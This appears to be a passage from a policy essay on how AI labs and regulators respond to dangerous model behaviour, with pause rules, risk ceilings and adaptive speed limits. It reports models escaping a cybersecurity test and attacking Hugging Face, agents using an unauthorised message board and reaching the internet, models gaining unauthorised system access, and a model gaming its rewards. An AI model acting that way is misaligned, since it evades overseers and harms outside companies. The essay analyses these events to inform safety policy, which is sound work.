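In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's statements describe several changes that followed:

- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
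- It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.
- It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, as it reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), though it did not say how many.
- It put safety and alignment work first in the queue for its new secure computing environments.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, so a fixed compute budget supports about a sixth less work if all of it is monitored. OpenAI also reported "great cost" and research delays but gave no total. Experts who spoke to *Fortune* estimated that the compute for investigating the attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

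It is hard to tell how much the incident caused these changes. In its statement, OpenAI cited both the attack and Astra's capabilities, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Either way, OpenAI had no plan that set the length of the pause in advance.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Its response, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was to pause outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to detect and block escape attempts. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review.

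Anthropic began its larger move of staff in April, before the incidents. It shifted about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy because it expected its exposure to grow faster than its defences. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria keep an emergency measure from ending just because people are tired of it, or from continuing after it has served its purpose.

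That early effort did not prevent the July incidents, because it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. Anthropic acted early enough but monitored the wrong indicator. Both companies were reporting on themselves, and neither gives incident rates from before and after the changes. Their accounts show that large reallocations are possible within weeks, but not how much harm these ones prevented.

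### What to fix and what to let vary

A rule cannot fix every outcome when a parameter is unknown. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Martin Weitzman, 1974) makes this point about pollution. A tax fixes the price of emitting another tonne and lets the amount of pollution vary, while a cap fixes the amount and lets the cost of meeting it vary. Weitzman showed that a cap is better when the harm from one more tonne rises steeply with the amount emitted, and a tax is better when the cost of cutting one more tonne rises steeply with the amount cut.

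The company faces the same choice. If it keeps the even split and fleet B's full workload, it will have between 6.25 and 25 incidents a month. If it caps incidents at 12 a month, it has to vary B's workload, cutting it to 35 percent of normal if B produces 160 harmful actions.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to a laboratory whose regulator does not know how productive safety research is. The model is the one Gan used for dividing compute, with its 18-month takeoff and 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed.

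| Rule | What it fixes | What varies | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | Development dates | Risk | How the laboratory uses its compute |
| Pause, with freed chips doing safety research | Development dates | Risk | That capability research has stopped |
| Risk ceiling | Monthly hazard | Length of delay | The hazard itself |

Gan sets each of these rules to delay development by 12 months if the productivity of safety research equals his fitted value. If productivity is half that value, the ceiling requires a delay of 25 months, and if it is a quarter, the delay is 52 months. The minimum shares still delay development by 12 months in these cases, but they reduce the risk by less. If safety research did nothing, they would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer running each dangerous model.

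### Can a regulator promise both a ceiling and a deadline?

A regulator may want to fix both hazard and delay, because too much hazard could cause a catastrophe and too much delay could let a rival take the lead. Gan shows that the regulator can fix both only if safety research is productive enough.

His ceiling on hazard is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times. The least time this can take is

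months needed = ln(57) / (productivity × 0.236)

Here productivity is relative to the fitted value, and 0.236 is how much safety knowledge a laboratory gains in a month if it uses every chip for safety research. The natural logarithm of 57 is about 4.05, so at the fitted productivity the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value, no plan can keep both promises. Slowing down or changing the order of the research does not help, because the laboratory cannot learn any faster.

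A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough, since this calculation leaves no chips for developing the final model. Gan therefore looks for a plan that would work. In his learn-then-replay plan, the laboratory uses all its compute for safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly one year later.

The second phase needs a smaller share of compute because the laboratory's compute doubles every six months. After a year it has four times as many chips, so it can match its original pace with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50, and use the other 87.5 percent for safety. With this plan, the laboratory keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, which is 21 percent above the lowest productivity at which any plan could keep them.

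| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Can it keep both promises? | Services lost over five years | Risk at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of learning first | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning first | 4.1% | 8% |

The last two rows show the value of better evidence. If a regulator could rule out every productivity below the fitted value, rather than only those below 0.69, the cost to customers would fall from 13 to 4.1 percent without any change in the technology. Both plans start with 7.5 months of nothing but safety research, so the regulator could begin and decide later whether to continue to 12. Deciding later helps only if better evidence on productivity arrives in those months, and nobody yet has a way to measure productivity.

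The plan is also harder at first than the 13 percent suggests. Customers get nothing for 30 months, and the loss looks small over five years only because compute, and with it the value of services, is much greater at the end. The model assumes that compute keeps doubling throughout, but a real laboratory without customers would need someone else to pay for the chips.

Learn-then-replay depends on early knowledge still protecting later models. If half of that knowledge stopped applying by the end, the plan would need 2.2 times the minimum productivity instead of 1.21 times. The ceiling also limits total risk only weakly. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk under learn-then-replay is 8 percent because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A limit on the total hazard would protect people more directly,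 though Gan notes that the same arithmetic about deadlines would apply.

### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a company learns how dangerous its technology is, whereas Gan's laboratory learns how to make models safer. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company can learn by building or deploying more of the technology, or by waiting. Building or deploying more can cause irreversible harm, since the company cannot scale the technology back down, while waiting delays the benefits. The company puts more weight on the gains relative to the harm than society does, and the regulator doesn't know how the company learns.

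Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each date and revises future limits as it learns. The company may go more slowly without a penalty. A simple version is to run fleet B at a quarter of its volume until testers have measured its failure rate.

The proof compares the speed limit with letting the regulator control the technology directly. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than direct control, and the speed limit does equally well. If the company knows more and chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have seen a reason for caution. Since the company is less cautious than society, that reason is good enough for society too, so the regulator does at least as well as under direct control.

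Of the rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a reason to replace it later. This matters because companies that expect a rule to change will act on that expectation.

The theorem gives the form of the rule, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. The rule protects against the company's private knowledge and motives, but not against a regulator's wrong initial estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous.

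### When the signal comes too late

An adaptive plan fails if nobody acts on the signals that should trigger a change. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this behaviour was. OpenAI now says some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It also calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate in hindsight, after improving its monitoring for the same kinds of behaviour.

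Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began checking its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. In its training environments, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

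Responsibility for the signposts can also become unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI closed its preparedness team in late July and divided the work among senior staff in other teams. The article argued that this left no single team with a complete view, although a later note mentions an executive who oversees the work.

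An adaptive plan is less useful when more of the harm comes before the signal or cannot be reversed after it. Some mistakes are easy to reverse. When Anthropic saw a model learning to game its rewards in February 2026, it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. A restart could not have undone an attack on another company's systems.

In Gan's scenario, the laboratory could have little time to react. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13.1, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. If the laboratory waited for the hazard to reach the ceiling and then took three months to respond, its pause would begin in month 16.1. By then, a pause with the usual share of compute for safety would raise the risk, because the current model would already be dangerous and little development would remain to benefit from new knowledge.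 Moving the freed research chips to safety work would still help, but only until month 16.7.

Delaying a pause can be right if safety research improves along with the models. When Gan assumes that the research becomes three times as productive and that half of early knowledge fades, the best time for a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. But waiting only reduces the risk from 30 percent to 27 percent, and a laboratory that planned to wait would lose far more than that if it missed the date.

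### When a company changes its promise

A trigger works only if the organisation still accepts it when its condition is met. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

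Anthropic's main reason was competition. The policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

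Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pause with published risk reports, external review and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. These give outsiders more to examine, but a missed goal does not stop development.

Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Their strongest point is that competition was foreseeable. A promise to pause is meant for exactly the situations in which pausing hurts the company, so one that lapses when rivals move ahead gives little protection. Others had also relied on the promise. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

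Anthropic's argument still has merit. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, one laboratory slowing down alone reduced the risk much less than all of them slowing down together. A fixed promise can also be wrong, because the people who made it knew less then than they do now. Anthropic's changelog lists four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026, which could mean that Anthropic learned more, weakened the policy, or both.

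The dispute is partly about who makes the commitment. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator wants what society wants, so it has no reason to abandon its speed limit and needs no outside enforcement. A company that also wants to stay ahead of its rivals has a reason to abandon its commitment. Both sides can therefore favour a rule that binds every developer, and in August Anthropic itself called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Mengesha cites experiments that also support such a rule. In them, people who did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing to avoid it, even when everyone wanted to avoid it. A public trigger that applies to everyone would remove some of that uncertainty.

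Until such a rule exists, a company can let new evidence change the trigger's value but fix in advance who may stop a run, who may restart it, and what they must show first. It can also let staff tighten a limit immediately but require notice and an outside review before anyone loosens it. In the fleet example, sending a fourth team to B by mistake causes 2.5 extra incidents a month, while taking that team away by mistake causes 5, so the company should require stronger evidence before taking it away.
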